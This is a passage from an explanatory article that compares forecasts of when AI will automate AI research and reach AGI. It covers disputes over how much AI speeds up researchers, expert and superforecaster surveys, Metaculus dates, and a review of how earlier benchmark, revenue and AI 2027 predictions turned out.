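Tadepalli also thinks the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff is far too high. He had earlier shown that making each researcher seven times as fast would explain most of the acceleration. But if the speedup were that large, he calculated, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, rather than give up its best AI. The 98% figure follows if making researchers seven times as fast is worth as much as having 7², or 49, times as many, because losing 48 out of every 49 is a loss of 98%.

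OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumption, keeping 60% of the headcount corresponds to a speed-up of √(1 / 0.6), or about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that an uplift of this size would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, though he expects the true uplift to be higher.

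This is a better question than asking for a multiple, because people have to say what they would give up. However, the answers come from OpenAI, not Anthropic. GPT-5.2 was also already useful, so the answers measure the gain since late 2025 and leave out AI's earlier contribution. That is close to the right comparison for the acceleration METR measured, but it misses the early part because the acceleration began in October 2025.

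Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason for Tadepalli's doubt. Its new Gemini models, Carbon and Neon, did very well on benchmarks in November, although its published figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research already decided which company was ahead, DeepMind should have had trouble catching up. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

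He also finds it suspicious that people respond more to evidence for earlier dates than to evidence for later ones. A forecaster who moved their date two years earlier because METR found a factor of 1.9 should have been willing to move it later if METR had found 1.1. Naam's data on short real-world task horizons came out the same month and pointed to later dates, so forecasters' reactions to it are a test of whether they update in both directions.

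### Forecasts of 2034, 2050 and later

Large surveys and public forecasting sites give much later dates than the AI Futures Project does. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, reports that the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, expected it in 2047. To count as AGI, an AI had to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

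Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The survey counts AGI as having arrived if most members of its expert panel would agree that it exists, and the median chance of this before 2100 was 80%. This implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), so the date by which the chance reaches 50% would be later. Lifland's medians already include the chance that AGI never comes, so comparing them directly with 2050 understates how far apart the forecasts are.

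In late July 2026, the median dates on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question has stricter criteria, including a robot that can assemble a model car. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second, so the difference in definitions accounts for most of the four-year gap. Metaculus and the institute both collected their forecasts before METR's report.

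Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, he gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. One of his biggest uncertainties is how much AI will speed up its own development, since nobody knows what happens when research has far more talent than computing power. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of AGI. Someone who defines AGI by the jobs AI has taken over could therefore agree with Alexander about the technology and still give a date about a decade later.

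Definitions explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert survey. TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is in most respects harder than beating the 90th-percentile professional. That difference should make the project's date later than the survey's, but the project gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Part of the gap may come from timing, since the experts answered in April and May, but most of it is probably disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

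Tadepalli suggests that this disagreement may be about the step from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats that step as more AI research, which a superhuman researcher would finish quickly. People who expect AGI much later often think that AI will also need data from other fields, such as how lawyers or managers judge their work, and that collecting those data takes time however good the researcher is. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, so it gives them little reason to change their minds about that step. They could accept that SAR may arrive in 2027 and still expect TED-AI decades later.

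## How earlier forecasts turned out

It is too early to check anyone's forecast of when SAR or AGI will arrive. But many of the same forecasters also predicted benchmark scores, company revenue and public opinion about a year ahead, and those predictions can now be compared with what happened.

### The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey

In December 2024, AI Digest began asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people. Most had come through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, so they weren't a random sample of AI researchers. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

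Five questions were about benchmarks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best known score on some of those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
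| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast for RE-Bench, the test closest to AI research, was almost exactly right. Many people who forecast scores between 0.9 and 1.2 had extrapolated from earlier rates of improvement. Those who forecast higher scores tended to argue that companies would train their models for such tasks. Some forecasts were above 1.82, which is about the highest average score the tasks allow.

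The match may be partly luck, because the result comes from running Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. A smaller group of 16 forecasters was further off, with an estimate of 0.93 on Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024).

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was so accurate because it mixed forecasts that were too low with others that were too high, which makes it a clearer case of luck. The median of forecasts made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. People who had seen o3 seem to have read slightly too much into one very large jump.

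The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some forecasters noted that the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

Forecasters could also give an 80% interval for each question. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the intervals should contain the result. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% did. This is a good record, but all the intervals for a benchmark are checked against the same result, so there are only five tests of the group's judgement rather than hundreds.

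### Revenue and public attention

Forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% intervals contained the actual figure.

The survey gave a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date. Epoch AI thinks about $6.4 billion would have been right for the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling even Epoch AI's figure gives $19.2 billion. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold. Forecasters extrapolated much as they had on the benchmarks, but this time the growth rate rose.

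Forecasters overestimated AI's effect on public attention. The survey's median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been about 0.4%, and it rose only to about 0.6%. Epoch suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from here than they had for benchmarks.

Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The company raised its ratings for hacking and acting autonomously, which had median forecasts of 60% and 65%, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which had a median of only 30%. It dropped the fourth category, persuasion, during the year. One event can't prove a 30% forecast wrong, but the written reasons suggest that many forecasters were wrong not to expect models to give useful help to non-experts.

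Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, also forecast far too little revenue, at about $17 billion. The median forecasts were too low on four of the five benchmarks, but she reports in Planned Obsolescence that she expected too much progress on nearly all of them, except FrontierMath. She calls her errors the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be.

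### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a story, but it contains many dated predictions that can be checked against real events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the story, gave each quantitative prediction a "pace of progress", meaning the speed of real events relative to the scenario. If the scenario has a score rise from 40 to 60 in six months and the real rise takes a year, the pace is 0.5.

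In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what AI 2027 had predicted. That figure depends heavily on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories before combining the categories, to keep those seven from dominating. A footnote explains that they care more about direct signs of what AI can do. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median gives 84%.

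Progress on SWE-bench Verified was well behind the scenario, which forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than forecast.

METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the *AI 2027* model that leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. Whether progress was on schedule or about a third slower than predicted therefore depends on which curve counts as the prediction.

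Uplift had the lowest pace, at 17%. In a comment at Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting uplift. They wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its trial in which AI slowed developers down. To illustrate the effect on the grade with made-up numbers, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, and the authors now think it rose from 1.03 to 1.23. Uplift grew by the predicted 0.2, but measured from the original 1.2, it rose by only 0.03, or 15% of the predicted increase.

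The authors raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75% in July 2026. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. It had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and had begun to grade uplift from public and internal models separately. Because the missed SWE-bench prediction no longer counted, some of the increase since February may come from the new method.

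The largest error in August was in the forecast of public attention, which was also one of the clear errors in the AI Digest survey. The authors wonder whether they chose a bad measure, because AI seems much more prominent to them than a year earlier even though the poll shows no change. They also found little sign of the scenario's "China Wakes Up" episode, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. The scenario was more accurate about Chinese models, which it put about six months behind the best American ones. The actual gap was about seven months.

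An outside review in autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had given a higher estimate. It put events only about a month behind the scenario after six months, or about 83% of the scenario's pace. Ramez Naam would put the pace much lower, because he compares the scenario's task lengths with work inside AI companies instead of with METR's tasks.

### From a pace to a date

The authors turn the pace into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and has AI automate coding around the start of 2027, 21 months later. At a constant pace,

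months from April 2025 to automated coding = 21 / pace

| Pace | Months | AI automates coding |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 | March 2028 |
| 65% | 32 | December 2027 |
| 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
| 90% | 23 | March 2027 |

These dates roughly match the ones the authors give. A pace of 65% also moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029.

This calculation assumes that the pace stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, and when they allowed for this, the period from automated coding to superintelligence moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Later, in November, however, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario, although uplift, a closely related measure, had been the furthest behind in February.

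A more basic assumption is that the scenario has the right events in the right order and only its speed is wrong. The grades can't test this, because they cover only the early part of the scenario. A scenario with the same predictions up to mid-2026, but with AI automating coding in January 2035, would have received the same grades. Stretching the 117 months from April 2025 to that date at a pace of 75% would give April 2038, more than ten years later than the same calculation gives for *AI 2027*. The grades are evidence for one date over the other only if there is already reason to believe that today's benchmark scores lead to automated coding within a year or two.

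### Experts who expected less

The AI Digest survey drew people who already took fast progress seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a broader panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. The panel's forecasts of benchmark results have been too low.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of very hard programming problems. According to its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. The institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

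A reader of the report pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time. Among ten such models with independent results, at least one would solve five or more about 39% of the time. The experts' forecast was still wrong, because the question asked for the best score by any model. But this one result is weak evidence that they misjudged AI's underlying ability by five years.

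The forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are harder to excuse. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The longest published horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours on 8 May. Most of the growth the experts expected by the end of the year had therefore happened before the survey closed.

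The same experts gave 2030 as their median for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success, and the superforecasters gave 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, or about ten months even at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. The experts' date therefore requires a very sharp slowdown. Some of them may have had good reasons to expect one, but it hadn't begun by the time they answered.

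Some forecasters who did well in 2025 also underestimated progress in 2026. Cotra's median forecast for METR's longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was around 40. If the reported figure of about one work week for GPT-6 Astra is right, the horizon is already near her 80th percentile.

### From one-year questions to the date of AGI

The survey forecasters' accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer early AGI dates to later ones. Epoch AI compared those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. The second group predicted the next year's benchmark scores slightly better, but a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

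People who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. He can hold that view without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because he may think that high scores leave most of the work still to do.

Having 421 forecasters also provides less evidence than it might seem, because they all answered questions about the same year and scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together when models improve. One unusually strong or weak model late in 2025 could have made most of the forecasts look too low or too high.

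An error that hardly matters over one year can ruin a longer forecast. Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become. But a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review by Scott Alexander, who found that the report assumed AI methods would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. At those rates, the report's estimate of efficiency is too low by a factor of 2.3 after one year and 65 after five. This error and a few smaller ones in the same direction were enough to make its predicted date wrong.

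Kokotajlo has a better long-range record. In 2021, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls almost entirely right. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't arrive. The forecast as a whole is still impressive for one covering five years, and a good reason to take his later ones seriously. But Alexander is also his co-author on *AI 2027*. And many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, so somebody was likely to get a lot right, and people remember this forecast partly because it did well.

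None of the median dates for AC, SAR or TED-AI has arrived, so no forecaster has a track record on the most important question. The earliest deadlines will provide little evidence about who forecasts better. At the start of 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. If it isn't, someone who gave 1% will have done only slightly better, because the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts is 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91.
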